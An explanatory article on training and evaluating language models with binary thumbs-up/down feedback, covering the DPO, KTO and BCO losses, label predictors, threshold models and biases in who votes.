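# Evaluating language models fine-tuned on binary feedback

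## Training a model on thumbs up and thumbs down

A chatbot's language model first learns to predict text from a very large collection. Developers then fine-tune it, which means training it further on a smaller body of data that shows what good answers look like. Some of that data consists of people's judgements. A judgement can be a binary label, which marks a single answer to a prompt as good or bad. The thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under a chatbot's reply collect these labels. A judgement can also be a comparison, in which a person picks the better of two answers to the same prompt. Researchers developed the best-known training methods, and most of the tests that go with them, for comparisons. Binary labels are cheaper and more plentiful, so developers train on them too, and then have to find out whether the training worked.

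Hugging Face's *Dataset formats and types*, a guide to the company's open-source training software, illustrates both forms with the same toy sentence:

| Kind of record | Prompt | Answer | Judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binary label | The sky is | blue. | good |
| Comparison | The sky is | blue. / green. | "blue." is better |

Marking "blue." good and "green." bad turns the comparison into two binary labels. The guide includes code for this conversion but not for the reverse, since a single answer has no recorded alternative to pair it with. Research papers often call binary labels point-wise and comparisons pair-wise, as the survey *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* (Song, 2026) does.

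### Implied reward and the DPO loss

Fine-tuning on judgements starts from a reference model, which is the model before this stage. Developers usually keep a frozen copy of it to measure how far the new model has drifted. They also need a reward, a number for how good an answer is. In the older procedure, they train a separate reward model on comparisons between answers to produce that number. They then apply reinforcement learning, in which the language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and each update makes high-scoring answers more likely, with a penalty for drifting from the reference model.

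Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way to skip the separate reward model. Write $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ for the probability that the model in training gives to answer $y$ after prompt $x$, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$ for the reference model's probability. The implied reward is the logarithm of the first probability minus the logarithm of the second, which is the same as the logarithm of their ratio:

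$$r_\theta(x,y) = \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$$

An answer that has become twice as likely has an implied reward of about 0.69, an answer whose probability has not changed has 0, and an answer that has become less likely has a negative implied reward. The reward is called implied because, if reinforcement learning had reached its optimum against some true reward with a drift penalty of strength $\beta$, the true reward would equal $\beta r_\theta(x,y)$ plus a term that depends only on the prompt. The probabilities of the two models would therefore determine the true reward up to that term.

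The prompt term is very hard to compute. In a comparison it does no harm, because both answers share a prompt and the term cancels when one subtracts one reward from the other. That leaves the loss of Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), the quantity that training drives down. For a preferred answer $y_w$ and a rejected answer $y_l$ it is

$$L_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\,r_\theta(x,y_w) - r_\theta(x,y_l)\,]\big)$$

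averaged over all the comparisons. Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1 and turns 0 into 0.5. The loss falls as the gap between the two implied rewards widens.

With a binary label there is no second answer to subtract, so the loss needs some other baseline.

### The KTO loss

Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, took their baseline from psychology. KTO stands for Kahneman-Tversky Optimization. In the prospect theory of Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, people judge an outcome as a gain or a loss relative to some reference point, and a loss weighs more heavily than a gain of the same size. KTO treats an answer's implied reward as the outcome and compares it with a reference point $z_0$:

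$$z_0 = \text{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(y' \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y' \mid x)\big)$$

$$v(x,y) = \begin{cases} \lambda_D\,\sigma\big(\beta\,(r_\theta(x,y) - z_0)\big) & \text{if } y \text{ has a good label} \\ \lambda_U\,\sigma\big(\beta\,(z_0 - r_\theta(x,y))\big) & \text{if } y \text{ has a bad label} \end{cases}$$

$$L_{\text{KTO}} = \text{average of } \lambda_y - v(x,y)$$

The KL divergence in the first line is the average implied reward of the answers that the model in training would write. It is zero when the two models are identical and grows as they diverge. The value $v$ is high when a good answer's implied reward is above that average or a bad answer's is below it. The weights $\lambda_D$ and $\lambda_U$ set how much desirable and undesirable examples count, and $\lambda_y$ is whichever of the two applies.

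For example, suppose that $\beta$ is 0.1, the usual default, both weights are 1, and the reference point has reached 3. A user gave a thumbs up to an answer whose log-probability was −120 under the reference model and is now −112. These values are so low because a whole answer is a long string of words, which makes its probability tiny. The answer's implied reward is 8, which is 5 above the reference point, so its value is $\sigma(0.5)$, or 0.62, and the loss is 0.38. Another user gave a thumbs down to an answer to a different prompt, and its log-probability has fallen from −90 to −94. Its implied reward is −4, which is 7 below the reference point, so its value is $\sigma(0.7)$, or 0.67, and the loss is 0.33. Before training, all implied rewards and the reference point were 0, so both examples had a loss of 0.50.

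The reference point stops the model from lowering its loss through a general habit, such as writing longer answers. Suppose such a habit raised the good answer's implied reward to 8 but also raised the average to 8. The good answer would then be level with the reference point, and its loss would be back at 0.50. Ethayarajh and colleagues argue that this pushes the model to learn what specifically made the answer desirable.

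A falling KTO loss does not prove that bad answers have become rarer. Suppose the bad answer had an implied reward of +1, meaning the model was now 2.7 times as likely as the reference model to write it. Because +1 is still below the reference point of 3, the loss would be 0.45, which is lower than the starting value.

If the two answers had belonged to the same prompt, the DPO loss would have been 0.26, because it depends only on the gap of 12 between the implied rewards of 8 and −4. Adding 5 to both rewards would not change the DPO loss. But under KTO, with the reference point still at 3, it would lower the good answer's loss to 0.27 and raise the bad answer's to 0.45.

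Computing $z_0$ exactly would require generating many new answers at every step, so in practice the software estimates it from a small batch of records. It pairs each prompt with an answer to a different prompt, averages the implied rewards of these mismatched pairs, and replaces a negative average with zero. Ethayarajh and colleagues prefer mismatched answers because the recorded ones are often conspicuously good or bad and would distort the average. They acknowledge that the estimate is biased. Hugging Face's *KTO Trainer*, the manual for a current implementation, recommends at least four records per step and warns that smaller batches give a poor estimate.

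The two weights matter because real feedback contains unequal numbers of good and bad examples. Ethayarajh and colleagues advise choosing them so that $\lambda_D$ times the number of good examples is between 1 and 1.5 times $\lambda_U$ times the number of bad ones. With one good example for every ten bad ones, $\lambda_U$ is 1 and $\lambda_D$ is between 10 and 15. They found this range by trial, and they suggest giving bad examples more weight when the main aim is to avoid bad outputs, such as toxic language. The weights partly reflect a decision about which mistakes matter, so an evaluator has to know them to judge the result fairly.

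$\sigma$ also flattens at both ends, so an example far from the reference point hardly influences training. With $\beta$ at 0.1, an example 50 units away has about one thirty-eighth of the influence of an example at the reference point. Ethayarajh and colleagues see this as an advantage, since a "good" answer to which the model assigns a very low probability may be mislabeled. They also concede that training may neglect difficult examples that the model needed.

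Other methods also train on binary labels. In *UNA*, Wang, Bi and colleagues (2024) count a thumbs up as 1 and a thumbs down as 0, rescale the implied reward to the same range, and train the model to reduce the difference between the two. *Personalizing LLMs with Binary Feedback* (2026) names KTO and Binary Classifier Optimization as the two representative methods for such labels. Binary Classifier Optimization trains a classifier, and Jung, Han and colleagues (2024) proved in *Binary Classifier Optimization for Large Language Model Alignment* that the classifier's loss is an upper bound on the DPO loss. KTO remains in use, for example in *Function-Level Execution Feedback for Code Preference Optimization* (2026), which bases its training of code-writing models on the KTO loss.

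### Predicting the label first

The other route also uses the two-stage procedure, but replaces the reward model trained on comparisons with a label predictor, a separate model that estimates the chance that an answer will receive a thumbs up. Developers train it as an ordinary classifier. If it gives an answer a chance $p$ of a thumbs up, the loss is $-\log p$ if the answer received one and $-\log(1-p)$ if it did not. A prediction of 0.8 therefore gives a loss of 0.22 for a thumbs up and 1.61 for a thumbs down. Developers then optimise the language model to write answers that the predictor scores highly, again with a penalty for drift.

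*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes training models at Meta on the heart-shaped "Love" reaction in the company's AI chatbot. Users leave a heart on about 0.1% of the chatbot's messages. The researchers assembled a million records, each containing up to ten turns of conversation, the user's latest prompt, the reply, and a 1 if the user left a heart or a 0 if they didn't. A 0 therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the user disliked the reply. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model on these records and used its predictions to forecast how users would receive a new chatbot model before its release and as a reward for training one. During that training, a 70-billion-parameter model wrote four candidate answers at a time, and one was selected for the next update. Two other reward models scored helpfulness and safety, with weights of 0.7 and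 0.3, while the predicted heart had a weight of 0, 0.1 or 0.3 in different versions.

A second Meta team trusted its label predictors less. In *CharacterFlywheel*, Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026) describe chat characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. They trained predictors for several user signals, including a thumbs up, a thumbs down, a heart, and whether the user continued the conversation within ten minutes. They kept only the thumbs-up and continuation predictors, and used them only to select training data. A model writes several answers to a prompt, a predictor scores them, and the best answer joins the training set if its score clears a cut-off. The main reward still came from comparisons by trained annotators, because the user signals stayed noisy even after heavy filtering. The team considers how to use such signals well in reinforcement learning an open question.

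A KTO run produces only the fine-tuned model. The two-stage route also produces a predictor, which an evaluator can test on its own before it influences any answers.

### The labels, the predictor and the fine-tuned model

The question "Did the training work?" can refer to the labels, the label predictor or the fine-tuned model, and each needs its own evidence.

Developers can test the labels by checking whether a thumbs up marks what they care about. This requires independent information about the same answers, such as a fact-check or an expert's reading. *WildReward* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) found cases where users reacted negatively after a model rightly refused a sensitive request. Such a label accurately records the user's displeasure but is misleading about the answer's quality.

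The test for a label predictor is easier. The developer sets aside some labelled records before training and checks the predictions against them. A predictor can match every one of these labels and still reproduce every fault in them. If users give correct refusals a thumbs down, an accurate predictor will predict low approval for those refusals.

The fine-tuned model is the hardest of the three to test, and it is the one that people will use. Set-aside labels are not enough to test it, because they belong to answers that an earlier model wrote. Fine-tuning changes what the model writes, and no user has yet labelled the new answers. Training metrics have the same limitation. The KTO software logs the average implied reward of good and bad answers and the margin between them, all calculated from recorded answers. A growing margin shows that the model increasingly separates answers labelled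 good from answers labelled bad. This is only indirect evidence about what the model will write next, although Hugging Face says a growing margin means the model is "generating better responses over time".

### Why the usual tests do not fit

The standard tests all rest on comparisons. The simplest is accuracy on held-out pairs, where developers keep some comparisons out of training and count how often a reward model scores the preferred answer higher. Chance gives 50%. A reward-model benchmark is a public, fixed collection of such items. In RewardBench, as *Beyond Rubrics* (2026) describes it, each item has a prompt, one chosen answer and one rejected answer. The best models now exceed 95% on it, according to *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025). *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) introduced a harder successor in which most items have three rejected answers, so guessing earns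 only 25%. To grade the language model itself rather than a reward model, developers use a win rate, the share of prompts on which a judge prefers its answer to another model's answer or a stored one. The judge may be a person, a reward model or an AI judge, which is a language model instructed to grade or compare answers. A win rate of 50% means the two sides are level. Nie and colleagues had their annotators rank pairs of answers throughout, which let them run all of these tests except the public reward-model benchmarks.

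A developer who has only binary labels cannot run the first of these tests on the set-aside records, because they contain one answer per prompt and the test needs two to compare. Public benchmarks supply pairs, but other people chose the prompts and judged the answers, and their standards may differ from those of the users who gave the feedback.

Win rates can still be computed, since the fine-tuned model and the reference model can both answer any prompt. But the judge decides which answer is better, while the label recorded whether an answer was good enough. How good an answer must be to earn a thumbs up, for a given prompt and user, is its threshold. Suppose the reference model would earn a thumbs up on 60 of 100 prompts. If fine-tuning makes the answers to those 60 slightly worse but still acceptable, and improves the other 40 enough to pass, a careful judge gives the fine-tuned model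 a win rate of 40%. That looks like failure, although approval has risen from 60% to 100%. If fine-tuning instead improves the 60 answers that users already liked and makes the other 40 slightly worse, the win rate is 60% and approval does not change.

Published experiments seldom run into this difficulty, because their binary labels usually come from richer data, such as comparisons or ratings. Ethayarajh and colleagues point out that the standard academic datasets consist of comparisons, and for most of their experiments they split each comparison into one good and one bad example. They also ran trials with a single answer per prompt, to check that KTO did not depend on the pairs, but they still measured success by win rates and benchmark scores. Jung and colleagues converted ratings into binary labels, counting a helpfulness score of 5 as a thumbs up and anything lower as a thumbs down.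 Peng and colleagues did train a reward model on reactions to single answers in real conversations, but they tested it mainly on pairwise benchmarks, including RewardBench. They added one test closer to the training data, in which the model had to predict whether a user's reaction would be positive or negative. None of these tests replaces observing how users respond to the fine-tuned model's own answers, and Ethayarajh and colleagues list deployment in real settings among the tests that methods like theirs still need.

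## What a label on one answer tells us that a comparison does not

Whether an answer earns a thumbs up depends on its quality and on the threshold it has to clear. A simple model separates the two. Let $q(x,y)$ be the quality of answer $y$ to prompt $x$, and let $t(x)$ be the threshold that a typical user applies to answers to that prompt. The chance of a thumbs up is

$$P(\text{thumbs up} \mid x,y) = \sigma\big(q(x,y) - t(x)\big)$$

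where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, as before. An answer exactly at the threshold has an even chance of approval. The difference $q - t$ is the log-odds of approval, meaning the logarithm of the chance of a thumbs up divided by the chance of a thumbs down.

In a comparison, both answers face the same threshold, so it cancels:

$$P(y_1 \text{ beats } y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big([q(x,y_1) - t(x)] - [q(x,y_2) - t(x)]\big) = \sigma\big(q(x,y_1) - q(x,y_2)\big)$$

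This is the Bradley-Terry model, the standard model of comparisons and the one behind the DPO loss.

Two answers to an easy prompt might have log-odds of 2 and 1, while two answers to a hard prompt might have log-odds of −1 and −2.

| Prompt | Answer | Log-odds of approval | Chance of a thumbs up | Chance of winning the comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | better | 2 | 88% | 73% |
| Easy | worse | 1 | 73% | 27% |
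| Hard | better | −1 | 27% | 73% |
| Hard | worse | −2 | 12% | 27% |

A developer who had only comparisons would learn that one answer beats the other 73% of the time on each prompt, but could not tell that users reject even the better answer to the hard prompt about three times in four.

Labels have the opposite weakness. Labels alone cannot show whether a prompt is hard because the model answers it badly or because its users expect a lot. Users approve the worse answer to the easy prompt far more often than the better answer to the hard one, but this does not make it a better answer. Suppose the two answers have qualities of 4 and 3 on both prompts, with a threshold of 2 on the easy prompt and 5 on the hard one. The answers to the two prompts are then equally good, and the users of the hard prompt are more demanding. Or suppose the threshold is 2 on both prompts and the answers to the hard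 one have qualities of 1 and 0. The labels would be the same in both cases.

The two kinds of data are still closely related. Suppose both answers to each prompt receive independent labels. On either prompt, the labels disagree 32% of the time, and when they do, the better answer has the thumbs up in 73% of cases, the same rate at which it wins a comparison. The prompts differ when the labels agree. Both answers get a thumbs up 64% of the time on the easy prompt and 3% of the time on the hard one. A comparison forces a choice in these cases too, so it doesn't record whether both answers were good enough or neither was.

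All this depends on assumptions about how people judge. In *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, Sun, Shen and Ton (2024) set out the assumptions that justify the formula for comparisons. Each answer has a fixed quality, each annotator adds a personal error to it and picks the answer with the higher total, and the difference between the two errors follows a standard logistic distribution. The 73% in the table is also correct only if people judge an answer against a standard as consistently as they judge it against another answer. This can be only roughly true, since people's ratings and rankings of the same answers sometimes conflict.

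### Decisions within a prompt and across prompts

A developer who picks the best of several answers to one prompt can ignore the threshold. *Poolwise* (2026) generalizes this. If a reward model's scores for all answers to a prompt shift by the same amount, comparisons between those answers don't change, and neither does pairwise accuracy or the choice of the best answer. But if the shift differs between prompts, answers to different prompts move relative to each other, which can change any decision that pools them.

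Suppose the developer wants to keep two of the four answers in the table as training data. Ranking them by log-odds would select both answers to the easy prompt. If the scores on the hard prompt were 3 points higher, the four scores would be 2, 1, 2 and 1, and the developer would keep the better answer to each prompt. A test on pairs of answers to the same prompt would give both sets of scores the same mark. *Poolwise* therefore tests reward models by having each one select the top 30% of a mixed pool of answers, then measuring the average outcome of those answers, such as their average user rating. *CharacterFlywheel* describes both kinds of decision at Meta. A predictor first chose the best answer to a prompt, and the threshold was irrelevant to that choice. That answer then had to clear a cut-off to enter the training set, so the threshold mattered.

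Comparisons can also show whether an answer is acceptable if the person judging can reject all the answers. *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling* (2025) adds this choice and calls it the outside option. The reward of an answer is then the log-odds that someone chooses it over the outside option. A reward above zero means that the answer is acceptable for that prompt, and the ranking of answers within the prompt does not change. A chatbot with such a reward model could decline to answer when every candidate scored below zero, whereas one with a reward model trained on ordinary comparisons could only send the highest-scoring candidate, even if none were acceptable.

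Comparing answers to different prompts recovers part of the information that comparisons within a prompt lose. Sun and colleagues see no theoretical reason to confine comparisons to a single prompt. They prove that if the quality of answers to each prompt is distributed symmetrically around a single peak, answers to different prompts differ more in quality, on average, than answers to the same prompt, so annotators should misjudge fewer pairs. Such comparisons would also put answers to all the prompts on a common scale, but the scale would have no fixed zero. Log-odds of approval of 2, 1, −1 and −2 predict the same comparisons, within and across prompts, as log-odds of 12, 11, 9 and 8, although users would approve almost every answer in the second case.

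### Theorem 4.2 in the KTO paper

Ethayarajh and colleagues prove a related result about KTO's values. The theorem leaves out the labels and weights, so the value of an answer under a reward function $r$ is simply

$$V_r(x,y) = \sigma\big(\beta\,(r(x,y) - z_0(x))\big)$$

Their Theorem 4.2 shows that for any reward function $r_a$ there is another, $r_b(x,y) = r_a(x,y) + h(x)$, that predicts the same comparisons and leads to the same optimal model but produces different values.

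In the proof, $h(x)$ is a constant $c$ other than zero. Both answers in a comparison gain $c$, so the comparison does not change. The optimal model doesn't change either. Under reinforcement learning with a drift penalty, the optimal probability of an answer is proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$. Adding $c$ multiplies this quantity by the same factor for every answer, and the factor cancels when the probabilities are scaled to sum to 1. The values, however, all go up if $c$ is positive and all go down if it is negative, because $\sigma$ always rises with its input. The table contains an example. With $\beta$ at 1 and the reference point at 0, rewards of −1 and −2 give values of 0.27 and 0.12, and adding 3 to both rewards gives values of 0.88 and 0.73.

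The theorem assumes that the reference point stays fixed when the reward changes. If the reference point were the average reward of the chatbot's answers, adding $c$ to every reward would also raise the average by $c$, and subtracting the average would cancel the change. The theorem therefore applies to users who hold every answer to a standard of their own, but not to users who judge each answer against what the chatbot usually gives them.

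The theorem also concerns true rewards, whereas the implied reward cannot show whether the answers to a prompt are acceptable overall. The implied reward comes from two sets of probabilities that each sum to 1, so no model can raise it for every possible answer to a prompt at once. Adding $c$ to the true reward of every answer would not change the optimal model's implied reward. A label predictor can show overall acceptability because it can give every answer to a prompt a high chance of approval.

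Ethayarajh and colleagues suggest that the theorem may help explain one of their experimental results. Human judges preferred the KTO model's answers to stored answers 73% of the time and the DPO model's 62% of the time. With GPT-4 as the judge, the figures were closer, at 65% and 60%. The suggestion is hard to accept because the human judges were making comparisons too, and the theorem is about differences that comparisons cannot detect.

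### Binary Classifier Optimization

Jung and colleagues connect labels to comparisons through the loss. Binary Classifier Optimization (BCO) uses the language model as a classifier, with $\beta$ times the implied reward $r_\theta(x,y)$ as the log-odds that an answer is good. Before a later correction, the loss is $-\log \sigma(\beta r_\theta(x,y))$ for a good answer and $-\log \sigma(-\beta r_\theta(x,y))$ for a bad one.

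The proof that this loss bounds the DPO loss from above takes a few lines. For a good answer $y_w$ and a bad answer $y_l$ to the same prompt, write $a = \beta r_\theta(x,y_w)$ and $b = -\beta r_\theta(x,y_l)$. Then

$$L_{\text{DPO}} = -\log\sigma(a+b) = \log\big(1 + e^{-a-b}\big)$$

$$L_{\text{class}} = -\log\sigma(a) - \log\sigma(b) = \log\big(1 + e^{-a-b} + e^{-a} + e^{-b}\big)$$

The second line has two extra terms, $e^{-a}$ and $e^{-b}$. Both are positive, so the classification loss is always larger. With the implied rewards of 8 and −4 from the earlier KTO example and $\beta = 0.1$, the DPO loss is 0.26 and the classification loss is 0.88.

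The extra terms become large when both answers have high implied rewards, or both have low ones. If the rewards were 28 and 16, the gap and the DPO loss would be the same as before, but the classification loss would be 1.84. To correct for this, Jung and colleagues subtract a shift $\delta$ from $\beta$ times each implied reward. They set $\delta$ halfway between the average for good examples and the average for bad ones. The bound still holds, because $\delta$ cancels in the DPO loss. For a single pair, this midpoint minimizes the extra terms, and in the example it lowers the classification loss to 0.87.

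#### What the bound does not guarantee

Lowering an upper bound on a loss does not necessarily lower the loss itself. Suppose the training data contain two prompts, each with one good and one bad answer. For the first prompt, $\beta$ times the implied reward is 2.8 for the good answer and 1.6 for the bad one. For the second, the values are −1.6 and −2.8. The shift is 0, so it has no effect. The classification loss averages 1.84 per pair and the DPO loss 0.26. Further training then moves both pairs to 0.4 and −0.4. The classification loss falls to 1.03, because removing the difference between the prompts lowers it by more than the smaller gaps between good and bad answers raise it. The DPO loss rises to 0.37, because those gaps have shrunk from 1.2 to 0.8.

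A separate shift for each prompt would prevent this, but a developer with one label per prompt cannot estimate one. KTO's reference point has the same limitation in practice because the software calculates one value for each batch. Jung and colleagues acknowledge that minimising an upper bound does not necessarily minimise the original loss, and that the gap may affect how well a model generalises.

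#### When good and bad labels come from different prompts

The proof also needs a good and a bad answer to the same prompt. In user feedback, a thumbs up and a thumbs down usually belong to different prompts, and the two groups of prompts can differ a great deal. If equal numbers of users rated each of the four answers in the table, 81% of the thumbs up would come from the easy prompt and 81% of the thumbs down from the hard one.

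The usual statistical remedy is density-ratio weighting. Let $p_+(x)$ be the share of good examples that have prompt $x$, and $p_-(x)$ the share of bad examples that have it. The developer multiplies the loss on each bad example by

$$w(x) = \frac{p_+(x)}{p_-(x)}$$

In the example, a thumbs down gets a weight of 4.2 on the easy prompt and 0.24 on the hard one. The weighted bad examples then have the same mixture of prompts as the good ones. Real prompts rarely repeat, so the developer has to estimate the ratio. One way is to train a small classifier to predict from the prompt alone whether the answer got a good or a bad label. If the predicted probability of a good label is $g(x)$, the ratio is $g(x)/(1-g(x))$, multiplied by the number of bad examples and divided by the number of good ones.

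After weighting, good and bad labels balance on each prompt, so the prompt no longer helps to predict the label. This brings the data closer to comparisons, but it removes the information about acceptability that comparisons lack. Weighting can't help with a kind of prompt that gets only one sort of label, because there are no examples of the other sort to weight. Where bad labels are rare, the few examples that have them get very large weights. Jung and colleagues included weighting of this kind in their first draft, from 2024, but left it out of the version published in 2025, whose experiments all use data with two answers to every prompt.

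#### The experiments

Jung and colleagues trained four base models from the Llama and Qwen families, with 3 to 8 billion parameters. They took two datasets of comparisons, UltraFeedback and Capybara, and split each pair into a good and a bad example. They used GPT-4o to judge the trained models' answers against the preferred answers in the test data. The plain classification loss always improved on supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model to imitate the preferred answers, but did less well than DPO. BCO, which adds the shift, performed about as well as DPO in most cases, while KTO generally did worse.

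Their third dataset, HelpSteer2, gives a better idea of what labels can add. It contains two answers to each prompt, each rated for helpfulness. The researchers converted the ratings into labels by counting only the top rating as a thumbs up. They dropped pairs with equal ratings, which left 7,221 pairs, and about 39% of the 14,442 answers had a thumbs up. Because the ratings in each pair differed, at most one answer could have a thumbs up, and in roughly 1,600 pairs neither did. DPO still learned to prefer one answer in these pairs, while BCO and KTO treated both as bad. BCO beat DPO with all four base models, but KTO beat DPO only with the smaller ones. These results are consistent with the extra information helping, but they don't establish it, because the methods also differ in their loss functions.

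The researchers then used HelpSteer2 to train two models that had already been through alignment training, and tested both on AlpacaEval 2.0 and Arena-Hard. In these benchmarks, an AI judge compares a model's answers with those of a fixed opponent. The figures are win rates in per cent, and those for AlpacaEval are corrected for answer length.

| Further training | Llama 8B, AlpacaEval | Llama 8B, Arena-Hard | Qwen 7B, AlpacaEval | Qwen 7B, Arena-Hard |
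|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.9 | 26.9 | 31.4 | 47.7 |
| DPO | 26.0 | 29.5 | 31.0 | 47.8 |
| KTO | 23.4 | 27.8 | 28.3 | 47.8 |
| BCO | 28.6 | 31.4 | 30.5 | 50.6 |

BCO has the highest Arena-Hard score for both models, but its margin of error, about two points either way, overlaps with DPO's. On AlpacaEval, BCO raised the Llama model's score a good deal and slightly lowered the Qwen model's.

Jung and colleagues also investigated why KTO lagged. In a Llama run on Capybara, KTO's reference point dropped to zero early in training and stayed there. They blame the rule that replaces a negative average with zero, which they argue keeps the model too close to the reference model. Ethayarajh and colleagues expect the estimated reference point to approach zero when a model has already had supervised fine-tuning on the good examples, as this one had, and they advise skipping the estimate in that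 case. The estimate can matter in other cases. When Ethayarajh and colleagues fixed the reference point at zero in a trial on UltraFeedback, the model scored about 4 points lower on both a school mathematics test and a reasoning test.

Jung and colleagues name the lack of real-world benchmarks with binary labels as the main limitation of their work.

### Training on split pairs and on real feedback

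Han and colleagues directly tested how much a reward model loses when it learns from labels instead of comparisons. Before they relied on heart reactions, they worried about credit assignment, which means working out what a piece of feedback is about. A heart at the end of a long conversation may be a response to the last message, an earlier one, or the subject the user brought up. Comparing two answers to the same prompt avoids this problem because only the answers differ.

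They used Anthropic's Helpful dataset, which consists of pairs with one accepted and one rejected answer. To create unpaired data, they kept one answer from each pair at random and labelled it 1 if annotators had accepted it and 0 if they had rejected it. They then trained three reward models:

- one on the pairs, with the Bradley-Terry loss
- one on the pairs, but with an ordinary classification loss on each answer
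- one on the unpaired answers, with the same classification loss, which is the method they used for hearts

The test measured how often each model scored the accepted answer higher in pairs it had not seen. The Bradley-Terry model was the most accurate. The model trained on unpaired answers was only about 3% less accurate, and the gap shrank during training and was marginal beyond 100,000 samples.

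Ethayarajh and colleagues found much the same for language models. They trained Mistral-7B on OpenAssistant, a set of ranked answers. The model trained with KTO on all the data won 65% of comparisons with stored answers. The one trained with KTO on a single answer per prompt, which cut the data by 72%, won 63%. The one trained with DPO won 60%. The margins of error, nearly 4 points either way, are too wide to rank the three, but removing the pairs clearly did little harm.

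These results show that a model can learn to rank answers without seeing two answers to the same prompt. They are weaker evidence about user feedback because the labels came from split pairs. An answer from such a pair is labelled good if it beat its rival, even if both were poor, so the label depends on the rival rather than on a threshold. Sun and colleagues interpret the score of a classifier trained on these labels as an answer's log-odds of beating a random opponent. Since every pair has one winner and one loser, an answer kept at random has an even chance of a good label, whether the prompt is easy or hard.

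Suppose that a developer trains a label predictor on equal numbers of user labels for each of the four answers in the table. A predictor that gives every answer a 50% chance has an average loss of 0.69. One that distinguishes only the prompts predicts 81% on the easy prompt and 19% on the hard one, and its loss is 0.49. One that also distinguishes the better answer from the worse has a loss of 0.47. More than nine-tenths of the possible improvement therefore comes from distinguishing the prompts. With labels from split pairs, distinguishing the prompts would bring no improvement. The predictor would have to learn to distinguish the answers to reduce its loss, which could then fall from 0.69 to 0.58.

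A predictor trained on user labels can do well in training while learning little about answers, a shortcut that isn't available when training on split pairs. A test on pairs would expose the shortcut, but in the work by Han and colleagues it was available only in their own product data, not in the experiment's training data. In the product data, hearts clustered in certain kinds of conversation, such as emotional bonding with the chatbot, recommendations and personal writing, and users often left them to end a conversation on a warm note. Hearts were also so rare that the researchers raised their share of the training data to 10%, whereas random splitting produces equal numbers of good and bad labels.

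Splitting pairs also leaves out most of the credit-assignment problem. The annotators chose between two final answers to the same conversation, so each label must be about the final answer, even after one of the two answers is discarded.

To imitate user feedback more closely, an experimenter could start with answers that people had rated one at a time. Each answer would be labeled against a fixed standard, as Jung and colleagues did with HelpSteer2, but only one answer per prompt would be kept for training, as Han and colleagues did. The discarded answers would supply the pairs for the test. A second version could keep more labels from some kinds of prompt than from others to measure how quickly accuracy falls.

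## Whose labels and which answers the data cover

The formulas so far assume that every answer gets a label. On a live chatbot, most answers get none, because voting is optional and few users do it. The labels also cover only the earlier model's answers, and collecting more labels of the same kind would fix neither problem.

### The chance of voting

Let $s$ be the share of answers that satisfy the user, $a_+$ the chance that a satisfied user votes, and $a_-$ the chance that a dissatisfied user votes. Suppose that satisfied voters always give a thumbs up and dissatisfied voters always give a thumbs down. The positive share of the votes is then

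$$\text{positive share} = \frac{s\,a_+}{s\,a_+ + (1-s)\,a_-}$$

If 80% of users are satisfied, and 1% of satisfied and 3% of dissatisfied users vote, 10,000 answers produce 140 votes:

| User | Thumbs up | Thumbs down | No vote | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfied | 80 | 0 | 7,920 | 8,000 |
| Dissatisfied | 0 | 60 | 1,940 | 2,000 |

Only 57% of the votes are positive. Now suppose satisfied users' voting rate rises to 2%, perhaps because a redesign makes the thumbs-up button easier to reach. Thumbs up increase to 160 while thumbs down stay at 60, so the positive share rises to 73%, although satisfaction has not changed. A developer who released a fine-tuned model in the same month might attribute the whole rise to the training.

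The odds of a positive vote equal the odds of satisfaction multiplied by $a_+/a_-$, or 4 × 1/3 in the first case. On the log scale of the threshold model, this adds $\log(a_+/a_-)$ to $q - t$. Here the added term is −1.1, which has the same effect as every user raising their threshold by 1.1. Differences in the ratio can therefore distort comparisons between prompts, as differences in thresholds do, and also comparisons between months.

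The separate counts can show a change in voting habits that the positive share alone can't. If voting habits stay fixed, a rise in satisfaction must increase thumbs up and reduce thumbs down. In the example, thumbs up doubled while thumbs down stayed at 60, so habits must have changed. But the counts still don't determine the satisfaction rate. The original 80 thumbs up and 60 thumbs down would also fit a rate of 40%, if 2% of satisfied and 1% of dissatisfied users voted. Without any assumption about who votes, the rate could be anywhere between 0.8% and 99.4%.

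### How often people vote, and which people

Published voting rates are low. BlenderBot 3 was a research chatbot that Meta opened to the public in 2022. According to *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions* (2023), its users gave a thumbs up to 2.6% of its messages and a thumbs down to 2.2%, and 31% of users voted at least once. *Reading Between the Lines* (Nam, Salawa and Chandra, 2025) studied 372 developers who used an internal coding assistant at Google over nine weeks. They voted on about 200 of 36,000 turns, or 0.6%. The researchers attributed this to people's reluctance to interrupt their work. Users of Meta's later assistant give hearts even less often.

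The BlenderBot data allow a rough check on the majority who don't vote. About 54% of the votes were positive. Crowdworkers, three per message, also judged about 6,200 messages that had received no vote. For 82.5% of these messages, at least two of the three rated the message good. If the crowdworkers' standard matched the users', and the voters' own labels were right, dissatisfied users were about 3.6 times as likely to vote as satisfied ones. This ratio is uncertain because the crowdworkers may have been more lenient than someone who wanted something from the chatbot.

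Written reactions are also more often negative than positive. Nam and colleagues used a language model to classify the sentiment of the developers' follow-up messages, and found about 7% of turns negative and 1% positive. They suggest that developers often need to complain or clarify to get a better answer, but don't need to give praise. In the conversations that *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025) analyses, only 1.25% of user messages contain positive feedback, because satisfied users often leave.

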